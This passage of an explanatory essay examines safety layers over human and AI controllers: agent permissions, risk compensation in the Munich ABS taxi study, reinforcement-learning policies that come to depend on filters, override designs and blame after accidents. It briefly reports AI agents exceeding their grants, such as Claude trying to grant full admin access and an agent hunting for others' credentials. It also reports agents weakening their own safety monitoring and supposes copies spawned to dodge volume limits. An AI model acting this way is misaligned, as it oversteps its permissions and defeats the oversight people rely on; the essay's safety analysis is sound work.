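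Their main concern is accountability. If an agent deletes a customer's records under Alice's login, the deletion appears in the log under Alice's name. They also want an agent's permissions to cover only what its task needs, partly because agents can act faster and on a larger scale than people. Narrow permissions would help even when a filter fails. In an incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to grant full administrative control. The classifier blocked this, but an agent without permission to grant such control couldn't have done so even if the classifier had missed it.

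Microsoft gives companies similar advice. It recommends a named human owner for each agent, separate roles for reading and changing data, and extra permissions that expire when a task ends. It also warns that permissions that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read private files and send email can leak the files.

The case for letting an agent share its user's permissions is mostly practical. The agent can start work immediately and do whatever the user could, while a restricted agent keeps running into limits that somebody has to adjust. Anthropic makes this point about sandboxes, which confine an agent to a closed-off part of the computer. They are safe, but somebody has to set up each new ability, and any task that needs the wider network breaks the isolation. If the agent asks its user for access every time, the user may start clicking "allow"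 without reading. Fisher and Galluzzo recognise this danger too and conclude that for consumers the secure option also has to be the easy one.

Narrow permissions can't replace a filter. An assistant that handles refunds must be able to send money, and its permissions don't distinguish a refund from a theft. Narrow permissions also fail if the agent finds someone else's password, and Anthropic has recorded an agent searching its user's files for other credentials after its own failed. But if the agent shares a user's login to email, bank accounts and company servers, any hazard the filter misses could be much worse. For agents inside a company, separate permissions seem clearly better than a shared login.

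Giving agents narrower permissions doesn't require a special rule for AI. Companies already give a new accountant less access than the finance director, and the same reference monitor checks them both. The way permissions change may need special treatment, though. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a system called Progent, which lets an agent's permissions shrink automatically during a task but requires separate approval before they can grow. For example, an assistant that has finished reading the inbox can lose access to it without approval, but would need approval to gain access to the bank account.

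Separate identities for an agent and its user are harder to arrange outside companies. An online shop often can't tell whether a customer or the customer's agent is placing an order, especially if the agent has the customer's password. Any check the shop makes on the order then applies equally to both.

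## Do people and learned policies adapt to a safety layer in the same way?

A shop that can't tell a customer from the customer's agent gives both the same checks, but the checks may not work equally well on both. Suppose a filter on file deletions misses 1% of slips, such as a mistyped folder name, and 20% of misunderstandings, in which a correctly typed command deletes something its owner wanted to keep. If nine in ten of a person's dangerous commands are slips and the rest are misunderstandings, the filter misses about 3% of them, but it misses about 18% of an agent's if those proportions are reversed. Test results from people would then be a poor guide to how well the filter works with agents.

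Controllers can also change because the layer is there. A driver may follow the car in front more closely after feeling how well the brakes work, and a policy that trains with a filter running may never learn to brake. In both cases, the layer receives more dangerous proposals than it otherwise would.

### The Munich taxis

Risk compensation means taking more risk because something has made an activity safer. The best-known study of it tested anti-lock brakes. These ease off when a wheel is about to lock, however hard the driver presses, so that the driver can still steer. In the 1980s a Munich taxi company fitted them to some of its cars and left ordinary brakes on the rest, which were otherwise identical. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) counted 747 accidents over three years. The cars with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

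The drivers' behaviour differed too. Instruments in 20 of the taxis recorded more extreme braking in those with anti-lock brakes. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a car had, reported sharper cornering, poorer lane-keeping and more close calls in the same group. Gerald Wilde, a Canadian psychologist, took this as support for risk homeostasis, his theory that people adjust their behaviour until the risk returns to a level they accept.

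Few critics deny that drivers adapt to safety measures, but many reject the idea that this adaptation cancels the whole benefit. O'Neill and Williams, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, argued in a 1998 rebuttal that too many safety measures had clearly worked for the theory to be true. Stability control, for example, greatly reduces fatal crashes.

Another possible explanation for the taxis' accident figures is that a car that stops faster than the driver behind expects may get hit from behind, however carefully its own driver behaves. By Wilde's account, the cars with anti-lock brakes had relatively few accidents that were the taxi driver's fault and relatively many that weren't. Leonard Evans of General Motors and a colleague found a similar pattern in ordinary cars in 1996. On wet roads, anti-lock brakes cut the risk of running into the car ahead by about 32% and raised the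 risk of being hit from behind by about 30%.

Later work supports the view that drivers partly compensate for safety features. Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997) observed taxis on the way to Oslo's airport and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead more closely. They found no comparable effect from airbags, which a driver never feels working. A 2009 analysis by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that anti-lock brakes cut cars' involvement in non-fatal crashes by about 6% but made almost no difference to fatal ones. Fewer cars hit pedestrians, but more ran off the road, and it isn't clear how much of that increase comes from riskier driving.

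If feeling the layer work encourages people to rely on it, a layer that acts once in a career should produce less compensation than one that acts on every wet corner. Some Auto GCAS test pilots did worry about compensation, but they thought the arrowheads on the display would encourage it.

### Skills that people lose or never gain

People can also get worse at whatever the automation does for them. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even though many seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

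Oh and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their racing-simulator study of gradual and abrupt filters. No one had a filter in the final session, partly so that the study could reveal over-reliance. The unassisted drivers' average lap time fell from session to session. Both filter groups were fastest with the filter on, then slowed down without it. Oh and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have relied on the filter too much and learned less.

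This is weak evidence. The filter groups would probably have slowed somewhat even if they had learned just as much, because the filters had been preventing crashes and excursions, each of which put the car back on the track at a standstill. It is better to compare the groups in the last session, where the gap was small and not statistically significant. Most people also had time for only one full lap in that session, at around three minutes a lap.

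Ten minutes is too short to forget how to drive, so any real effect here would mean that people failed to gain skill. Oh et al. propose adding a coaching stage that prompts the driver before the filter has to act, without intervening in the controls. A driver who responds still practises the correction.

### What a policy learns inside a filter

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. If a filter is running, the reward depends on the action the filter outputs. When the filter turns two proposed actions into the same action, both proposals earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't make the policy more likely to propose the safer one.

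Suppose a policy controls the car that starts 40 metres from a wall at 20 m/s, and is rewarded for stopping as close to the wall as possible. It could learn to hold the accelerator down all the way and still earn nearly the maximum reward, because the switching layer would brake for it and stop the car about 5 centimetres short. Without the layer, the same policy would hit the wall at about 24 m/s, or 85 km/h.

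Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested how often this happens. They trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, ten for each combination of task, learning method and safety layer. In the docking tasks, the layer enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. They then tested each policy with the layer on and off.

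In the experiments, policies sometimes became dependent on the safety layer they were trained with. In the two-dimensional docking task, policies trained with one type of layer succeeded 92% of the time with it on and 34% with it off. Pendulum policies trained in the same way did equally well with the layer on or off. Even within one set-up, whether a policy became dependent varied with the random seed used in training.

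A small penalty for each intervention made dependence less likely. In the three-dimensional docking task, policies trained with the penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the layer and 92% without it. But in two dimensions, success still dropped from 73% to 46% when the layer was off.

Success rates can also hide unsafe behaviour. Another layer used a safe set worked out in advance. Two-dimensional docking policies trained with it but without the penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the layer on and 83% with it off, so by that measure they didn't depend on it. But with the layer off, they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt, while policies trained with the penalty did so on about one step in 565. Policies trained with neither a layer nor a penalty also broke the limits about half the time, which suggests that the layer didn't cause the speeding but let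 the policies succeed without learning to avoid it.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, ran a cleaner test of what happens when a filter is removed. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, then tried each version in 1,000 random layouts.

| What the policy trained with | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
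| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse when the filter was removed than the policy trained without one. The robot's ordinary reward already subtracted a point for hitting an obstacle. With the filter on, the robot avoided collisions during training, so the policy had little chance to learn from that penalty.

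Yang and colleagues' safety penalty works even when nothing gets hit, because it depends on what the policy proposed. In the notation used for the car, it adds this to the reward, apart from a scaling factor:

min(dh/dt + αh, 0) + exp(−‖u − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

Here u is the proposed command, dh/dt is the rate at which it would change the safety margin, and u_safe is the command after filtering. The first part of the formula is zero if the proposed command satisfies the safety rule and negative if it violates it. For the car at 30 metres from the wall, with 5 metres of margin and the driver asking for +2 m/s², the first part is −25 + 10 = −15. At 40 metres, the same request makes it zero. The rest of the formula is zero when the filter leaves the command unchanged and approaches −1 as the correction grows. The constant σ sets how large a correction must be before this penalty becomes substantial.

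In the basic test with the filter off, the penalty accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and adding the filter to training gained less than a percentage point. The filter helped more when the team added random disturbances to the robot's motion. Training with both then gave 91.7% success, against 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter also kept the robot safe during training, which matters if the training happens on real hardware. Yang and colleagues wanted to do without a filter after training because noisy sensors and limited computing power make one hard to run on a humanoid robot. Their humanoid climbed steps 30 centimetres high without one.

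### The same filter on policies that never trained with it

Engineers can also do the opposite and add a filter to a policy that has never had one, which a controller-agnostic layer is supposed to allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Turning Safety into Competence* with four-legged robots playing a game in which an attacker has to get past a defender. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

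In simulation, the policy that had trained with the filter avoided such failures in 88% of games. Four other policies, trained by other methods and then given the same filter, avoided them in 69% to 77%. The filter made three of the four safer, but it also made three of the four win less often. The largest drop in win rate was from 68% to 46%, for a policy that became no safer.

Wu and colleagues blame the frequent interventions. The other policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some situations, and the corrections spoiled their play. That explains the lost games but not the lower safety, since a filter with a valid guarantee would have protected all five policies equally. This filter used neural networks to estimate danger, so its protection was only approximate. An approximate filter has more chances to fail when a policy keeps proposing unsafe actions.

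*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from training with the filter in place. In a simulated driving task, policies trained through the filter scored 19.2 on average, while policies that only had it applied to their actions scored 9.0. The share of safe runs was also slightly higher, at 100% against 98.4%. New policies trained through a finished, frozen filter did almost as well. So a filter can be used with a new policy without changing the filter's rules, but the policy may need training to work well with it.

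In a third experiment, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained policies that choose both a command and how long to wait before sending another. Policies trained with the safety layer learned to wait longer, which saves communication. For policies trained from the start without the layer and its penalty, the waits were 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter, and control was worse on two of the three machines. This shows that training with the layer helps, but not what would happen if the layer were removed from a policy trained with it.

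A theoretical result also supports training with a filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a policy can train through a filter without knowing anything about it and still eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The result requires the same filter to be running after training. The guarantee covers the policy and filter together, so a policy that is useless on its own could still satisfy it.

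Dependence is therefore harmless while the filter stays on, but some real layers, including Auto GCAS and Airbus's protections, can switch off when equipment fails. Losing the layer could then be worse than never having had it for a policy like the filter-only policy in Yang and colleagues' test.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People and policies both respond when an intervention has consequences for them. According to Wilde, the Munich company later made its drivers pay part of their repair bills and threatened to dismiss those with bad records, and accidents fell considerably. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for triggering the layer serves much the same purpose. Penalizing people is riskier, though, because a driver who gets into trouble for triggering the layer may look for a way to switch it off.

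A driver keeps adapting for years, and can forget a skill and learn it again. Most learned policies stop changing when training ends, so a policy that can brake without help in June can still do it in December. An agent built on a language model also has a fixed network, but every block and explanation becomes part of the text it works from, so it can change its approach within minutes.

Dependence on the layer is also much easier to detect in a policy than in a person. Engineers can switch the layer off in a simulator and run the policy a thousand times before deploying it. An airline can test its pilots in a simulator too, but only for a few hours a year, and the pilots know they are being tested.

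Finally, the style of correction that suits people may be bad for training policies. Drivers preferred the filter that intervened early and gently. Hamilton and colleagues got their best policies from layers that took over only at the last moment, probably because this left the policies free to explore up to the limit. A designer could train a policy with late takeovers and give human drivers gentle corrections, using the same safe set for both.

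### A thousand proposals a day, or a million

Even a controller that never adapts can overwhelm a fallible layer by sending it enough work. The expected number of missed hazards is

missed hazards per day = N × p × m

where N is the number of proposals per day, p is the share that are unsafe and m is the share of unsafe ones that the layer misses. Suppose 0.1% of proposals are unsafe and the layer misses 5% of those. A person who sends 1,000 proposals a day makes one unsafe one, and the layer misses 0.05 a day, or one every 20 days. A system of agents that sends 1,000,000 makes 1,000 unsafe ones, and the layer misses 50 every day.

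To bring those 50 back down to one every 20 days, the layer could miss only one unsafe proposal in 20,000 instead of one in 20. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take a test of about 60,000 unsafe proposals without a single miss. False interventions grow as well. If the layer wrongly blocks 0.5% of safe proposals, the person loses about five actions a day and the agents lose about 5,000, which is far too many for anyone to review carefully.

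If a million proposals also do a thousand times as much useful work, the harm per task hasn't changed. When the proposals come from a thousand separate users, each user faces the same risk as before. But a company that runs them all on a single database faces more risk, because that database has to survive all 50.

The number of unsafe proposals matters for any classifier with a known miss rate, such as the one that checks Claude Code's commands. If a safety layer has a guarantee whose assumptions hold, its miss rate m is zero, so no unsafe proposals get through even if the controller adapts by making more of them.

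If an assumption fails, the controller's behaviour matters again. On the wet road, where the layer overestimates how well the brakes work, a driver who slows down 60 metres from the wall will never discover the mistake, but a policy that has learned to leave the braking to the layer will crash the first time.

### Copies that make the same mistake

The figure of 50 missed hazards a day is an average, and the misses may not be spread out evenly. Suppose a software update makes a common command dangerous, 1,000 agents propose it that afternoon, and the layer has a 5% chance of missing the hazard. If its errors were independent, about 50 of the commands would get through, and nearly always between 30 and 70. But if the agents are copies of one model in the same situation, they may all send the same command, and a layer that follows fixed rules will either block every one or, 5% of the time,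 let all 1,000 through. The average is still 50, but an organisation that can repair 50 mistakes may not be able to repair 1,000.

People share errors too. For example, every Lion Air pilot had manuals that didn't describe MCAS. But a thousand people rarely make the same mistake in the same minute, and the first to make it can warn the rest. Copies of a learned policy do have the advantage that a single correction can fix all of them overnight.

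The layer may also make the same errors as the controller. If an agent and the classifier that checks it learned from similar data, both may misread the same ambiguous instruction. The classifier's average miss rate would then understate how often it misses that agent's errors, though it could still be about right for a person who makes different kinds of mistakes.

### Measuring traits in place of identity

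None of this requires the layer to know whether its controller is human. A person can write a ten-line script that sends a million orders, while an AI assistant may send three emails a day. The script is dangerous because of its speed and volume, which a layer can measure directly. The layer can also record how often it corrects a controller and what kinds of mistake it finds. These measurements are more precise than the labels "human" and "AI", which become less precise as people do more of their work through software.

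A layer that uses such measurements can still be controller-agnostic. The payment filter that kept a running total for the plumber already treated past payments as part of the situation. Similarly, a filter could require extra confirmation from any controller that has sent more than 100 commands in the last minute, so a person and an agent with the same recent history would get the same response.

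The main difficulty is that a new controller has no history. Even after a thousand proposals with none unsafe, the true unsafe rate could be as high as about 0.3%, three times the rate in the example above. An agent can build up that record in an hour, while a person who types 20 commands a day needs 50 working days. Until then the layer has to start from some assumption, and the best information available is probably whether the controller is a person or a particular model. The record can also go out of date when a developer replaces the model behind an agent, even though the agent keeps its name and login.

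Some traits are hard to measure from a single controller's record. To spot shared errors, the layer has to know which agents are running the same model. That is a kind of identity, but it is more useful than the label "AI". The layer also has to count an agent's copies together when it enforces volume limits. Otherwise, an agent that reaches its limit of 100 commands a minute could start ten copies of itself, each well below the limit.

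## Who should be able to override a safety layer, and who is responsible afterwards?

The safety layer will eventually block an action that the controller still intends to take, however good the controller's record. Designers usually decide in advance which one prevails, by including or omitting an override. Their choice also affects who gets the blame if something goes wrong.

### Override designs in use

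Pilots can't override Airbus's hard limits in normal law. Some limits of this kind exist mainly to save money. Rogers describes an airline that capped the engines of its A319s at 22,000 pounds of thrust each, although the aircraft's certificate allowed 23,500 and the engines could produce 30,000. Caps like this reduce fuel use and engine wear, but the pilot can't get the extra thrust even in an emergency.

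The MD-90 airliner let pilots override a similar limit. Its throttles normally stopped at a bar, but a pilot could force them through it to get over 30,000 pounds of thrust from engines rated at 25,000 or 28,000. The extra force needed made accidental use unlikely. The override removed only that limit, and the engines' overspeed protection stayed on.

Some airliners have a stick pusher, which moves the control column forward when the aircraft is about to stall. If a fault sets it off, pilots of the Embraer EMB-145 can disable it with a button on the yoke that also disconnects the autopilot and the elevator trim. Some older aircraft had no switch for this, so the crew had to hold the column back by force.

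People can also turn a layer off in advance, as F-16 pilots can with Auto GCAS. This works well for a danger they can foresee, such as a planned low pass, but the layer can't protect them from anything else that happens while it is off.

The most cautious design requires a second person's consent. A train driver under ETCS needs the signaller's permission to pass a failed signal. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

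Several of these designs depend on the controller being human.

| Design | Example | With a learned policy as controller |
|---|---|---|
| No override | Airbus hard limits | Works the same way |
| Extra force | MD-90 throttles | Sending a larger number takes no effort, so the override needs another cost, such as a small quota |
| Deliberate switch | EMB-145 button | The policy may learn to use the switch whenever the layer lowers its reward |
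| Switching off beforehand | Auto GCAS off switch | The developer or operator decides before the policy starts |
| Second person's consent | ETCS | Works if that person has time and independent information |

### Arguments for giving people the last word

Rogers gives three more examples besides the Warsaw accident to support his argument about unforeseen situations. The F-16's original limits took no account of a deep stall, which pilots later met in flight. The limits left them too little control to recover, so they had to eject, and the designers eventually added a manual override. Airbus gave the A300 a monitor that reset the cockpit displays if the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second, on the assumption that it never would. During one upset, all the displays temporarily went blank. Boeing's director of flight testing also told Rogers that lightning had welded both of an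 aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes in place.

A pilot in such a situation can look outside, feel the aircraft move and compare instruments. But this supports an override only for a controller that has information the layer lacks. A remote operator watching the layer's own camera feed may have none, but a learned policy with radar could detect an obstacle in fog that a camera-based layer missed. Connecting the radar to the layer would usually be safer than giving the policy an override, since the layer could then check the radar data whichever controller was in use.

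Pilots also have a strong reason to be careful because they could die in a crash, and a learned policy could not. However, a remote drone pilot isn't in physical danger either, and in Tempe Elaine Herzberg bore the greatest risk with no say in how Uber set up the car. The argument is strongest when the person overriding the layer is the only one in danger, like a lone test pilot over a desert. It also supports a right to stop more than a right to carry on. A robotaxi passenger could reasonably have a button that makes the car pull over, but a button that makes it ignore a pedestrian would put someone else at risk.

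People may also have a legal duty that an AI lacks. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation, and may break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. Rogers thinks a person with this responsibility should have matching control. But regulators have approved Airbus's hard limits, so the rule evidently doesn't oblige manufacturers to provide an override. Another way to match responsibility with control would be to make the designer responsible for any decision the pilot couldn't change.

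Finally, society can hold a person to account. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, accepts this as a reasonable ground for treating people differently from machines. But the accountable person doesn't have to be at the controls. In the Citigroup case, Britain's financial regulator faulted the company for not having a hard limit. It could likewise fault a company whose AI overrode a warning. An identifiable person or company must therefore be responsible for an AI's override, but the need for accountability doesn't by itself rule out such overrides.

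### When the people are wrong

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators overrode a safety system that was working correctly. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers accidentally cut off the water supply that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down and backup pumps started, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Elish explains that the operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the remaining pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

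The operators were under stress, with alarms going off, and they also had worse information than the automatic system they could override. The system received a reading of the cooling water that the control room didn't display, so the operators had to infer the amount from a different tank, which stayed full throughout.

Overriding well also takes time. Hobbs and Li recommend requiring a person's approval only where there are long gaps between decisions, as in route planning. When a safety layer acts in the last second and a half before impact, the pilot has almost no time to judge whether it is right, so an override would depend mostly on reflexes.

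In some situations the operator has nothing useful to add. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses a control-room fault in which the alert system is much more accurate than the operator. Given the consequences of each kind of error, a rational operator would follow the alerts every time. Letting the operator act against them could then only make the average result worse.

### A decision rule

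These arguments can be combined into a simple rule. Let q be the chance that the controller is right when it and the layer disagree. Allow the override if

q × U > (1 − q) × W

U is the harm from wrongly upholding a block, and W is the harm from wrongly overriding one. The left side is the expected harm if the layer's decision always stands when it and the controller disagree, and the right side is the expected harm if the controller's decision always stands.

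Suppose q is 0.1, so the controller is right in one disagreement out of ten. If the two harms are equal, the expected harm is 0.1 from upholding the block and 0.9 from overriding it, so the block should stand. If wrongly upholding a block does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the figures are 1.0 and 0.9, so overriding is slightly better. The two options break even when wrongly upholding a block does nine times as much harm.

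Under this rule, the case for the MD-90's throttle override is strong. Rogers reports simulated take-offs in which a Boeing 777 met wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The aircraft lost 380 feet on average with 74,000 pounds of thrust per engine and 200 feet with 90,000. A pilot with 300 feet to spare would survive only with the stronger engines. A needless push through the bar might only wear out an engine, so the override could be worth having even if pilots were wrong 99 times out of 100. But Rogers notes that too much thrust can make some aircraft harder to control, which would raise W.

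The same rule can justify equal or unequal treatment. As an invented example, suppose q is 0.3 for one pilot and 0.05 for one learned policy.

| U compared with W | q needed for an override | Pilot (q = 0.3) | Learned policy (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Above 0.50 | No override | No override |
| 5 times as large | Above 0.17 | Override | No override |
| 30 times as large | Above 0.03 | Override | Override |

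If the values of q were swapped, perhaps because the pilot was exhausted and the policy had better sensors, only the policy would get the override in the middle row. The rule is the same for all controllers, but its inputs may differ.

A controller's general reliability doesn't determine q, because q covers only disagreements. If a controller stands by every blocked proposal,

q = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p(1 − m)]

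where p is again the unsafe share of proposals, m is the layer's miss rate, and f is the share of safe proposals that it wrongly blocks. In the earlier example with a million proposals a day, p was 0.1%, m was 5% and f was 0.5%. The layer would correctly block 950 proposals a day and wrongly block about 5,000, so q would be 0.84. If it wrongly blocked only one safe proposal in 10,000, q would fall to about 0.1. This suggests that reducing false interventions does more than make people trust a layer. It also weakens the case for letting them override it.

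With that better layer, a controller that made a tenth as many unsafe proposals would have a q of about 0.5. The case for allowing an override is therefore stronger when the controller is more reliable, whether it is a person or an AI.

A second person's consent can also raise q. Suppose q starts at 0.1, and a reviewer approves 80% of the right overrides and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 31% of the approved overrides would be right, which lowers the break-even ratio from 9 to 2.25. But q stays at 0.1 if the reviewer approves everything or repeats the controller's mistakes.

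The rule's main weakness is that designers need to estimate q, and Rogers's best examples are situations nobody had imagined. Past disagreements are little help in estimating q for such situations. A layer may also perform worst in them, because its designers built it for the situations they had thought of. This is a good reason to include a difficult, well-recorded override in an airliner even if the estimated q falls somewhat short. The argument is weaker for a learned policy, which may also behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training.

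### A safety pilot above a neural network

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) worked out who should hold these powers in a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly the test aircraft, either the X-62 VISTA or a modified Learjet, into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a person. A safety pilot and a test engineer would be on board the test aircraft.

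The network's commands would go to a nearest-action filter, which keeps the aircraft inside a geofence and away from the lead aircraft. A separate monitor would check quantities such as speed and angle of attack and hand control to the safety pilot if any went outside its limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe the pilot as another form of run time assurance, though a "nondeterministic" one.

The pilot and engineer could adjust the filter's risk setting or turn it off. The pilot could also take control at any time, and the pilot's commands would then bypass the filter. The network could send flight commands to the filter, status reports to the crew and data to a recorder, but it could not adjust, turn off or bypass the filter. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, which is a good reason to keep the off switch away from the agent being controlled.

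The design also limits what the crew can do. The safety pilot should be flying when they change the geofence, and software must check that the aircraft is far enough from the new fence to stay inside it before the fence reaches the filter. The pilot's request to take control also goes through the envelope monitor, so it depends on that monitor working. The list of possible accident causes includes a pilot who is distracted, overloaded or unconscious. An unconscious pilot couldn't take over, but the filter would still be running.

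The unequal treatment makes sense here because the network is being tested, while the safety pilot should be able to see the lead aircraft at all times and has the "final say in the safety of flight". But taking over from the network and bypassing the filter are separate powers, and the pilot doesn't necessarily need both. In the Guardrails tests on the VISTA, the safety layer also supervised a human pilot. Have Leash could similarly keep its filter on when the pilot takes over from a working system, with a separate switch to turn the filter off if it is faulty.

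The answer might also change once nobody is on board. The test aircraft stands in for an uncrewed one that would eventually take orders from the lead pilot, who may not always be able to see it. The lead pilot would probably have a lower q than a safety pilot in the cockpit. Letting the lead pilot call off the manoeuvre would still make sense, but the case for letting them switch off collision avoidance would be weaker.

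### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act deliberately treats people and AI unequally. It requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to let people oversee the systems effectively. According to the European Commission, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Stopping safely is easy for software that ranks job applicants, but an aircraft can't simply halt in flight, so its stop button would have to start a fallback.

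These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

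Different rules apply to aircraft and machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, but the aviation authorities keep their own approval system. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

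The Act's oversight article gives people power over an AI's output. It doesn't directly address whether a person may override a safety layer, and a layer that follows fixed rules may not count as AI. But a layer based on a neural network could count as a safety component, the amended Act's term for AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. If such a layer is high-risk, the people overseeing it would need some way to disregard it. However, the Act requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", which probably leaves room for a hard limit where an override would do more harm than good.

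A commentator in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that people treat human oversight as a "panacea", although overseers don't always judge an AI's decisions well. A legal right to override helps only if the person has the information and time to use it.

### Who gets the blame

When an operator doesn't use an override, or uses it wrongly, investigators and the public have an obvious person to blame. Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over and so protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

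After the Three Mile Island accident, newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described problems throughout the plant but wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident, and that people had also designed the misleading control room. She argues that "human error" in public discussion usually means the operator's error, not the designer's.

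Certification can also shift responsibility onto the pilots. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the crew then fails to cope, as on Air France 447, the autopilot has officially worked correctly, so the failure is attributed to the pilots alone.

In Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although Uber's software had also failed to recognise Elaine Herzberg. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats this as a typical moral crumple zone. The driver pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber.

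Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents, so it can't show how common the pattern is. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) tested for the pattern using invented stories. In one, a driver fails to change lanes to avoid a man in the road, and the car's software could override him but doesn't. When both made mistakes, as in this story, participants blamed the driver more than the software. When only one made a mistake, such as when the software overrode a good decision, they blamed that one.

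Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the operators had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned, and because inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the story became public.

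An operator can also deserve part of the blame. *What's my role?* (2024) maps the responsibilities behind the Tempe crash and finds that the safety driver was blameworthy for failing to watch the road. It also faults Uber for underestimating how easily people come to trust automation and for not monitoring whether the driver was paying attention. Blaming both seems fairer than choosing between them, because the driver chose to look away from the road after Uber had chosen to make her the only fallback.

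*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking, before assigning blame, whether the operator's role expected too much or included conflicting duties. The Lion Air crew's manuals hadn't mentioned MCAS, so it would be unfair to judge the crew as if they had understood their options. The same question applies to someone who approves an AI agent's fiftieth command of the day. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that companies can use a "human in the loop" to shift liability to users and contractors.

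*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that a computer can't bear moral blame, so blaming it may let the responsible people and companies escape. A published error rate can make this easier. If a company advertises a filter that misses 5% of dangerous commands, an accident caused by a missed command can look like nobody's fault, even though someone decided that a 5% miss rate was good enough to put the filter into use.

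A reasonable starting point is to hold people responsible for the choices they really had. If a hard limit causes an accident that the pilot was trying to prevent, most of the responsibility belongs to those who chose and approved the limit. If the pilot had a usable override, enough time and good information, the pilot shares the responsibility. If a company gives an AI agent the right to override, the company should be responsible for how the agent uses it. Courts may divide legal liability differently, partly because the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue.

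Investigators need good records to apply this. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) recommends logging both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. For a safety layer, that means recording the proposed action, the reason for the block, what appeared on the operator's display, and how long the operator had to respond. In Tempe, such a log would have shown that the driver got no alert when the one-second wait began.
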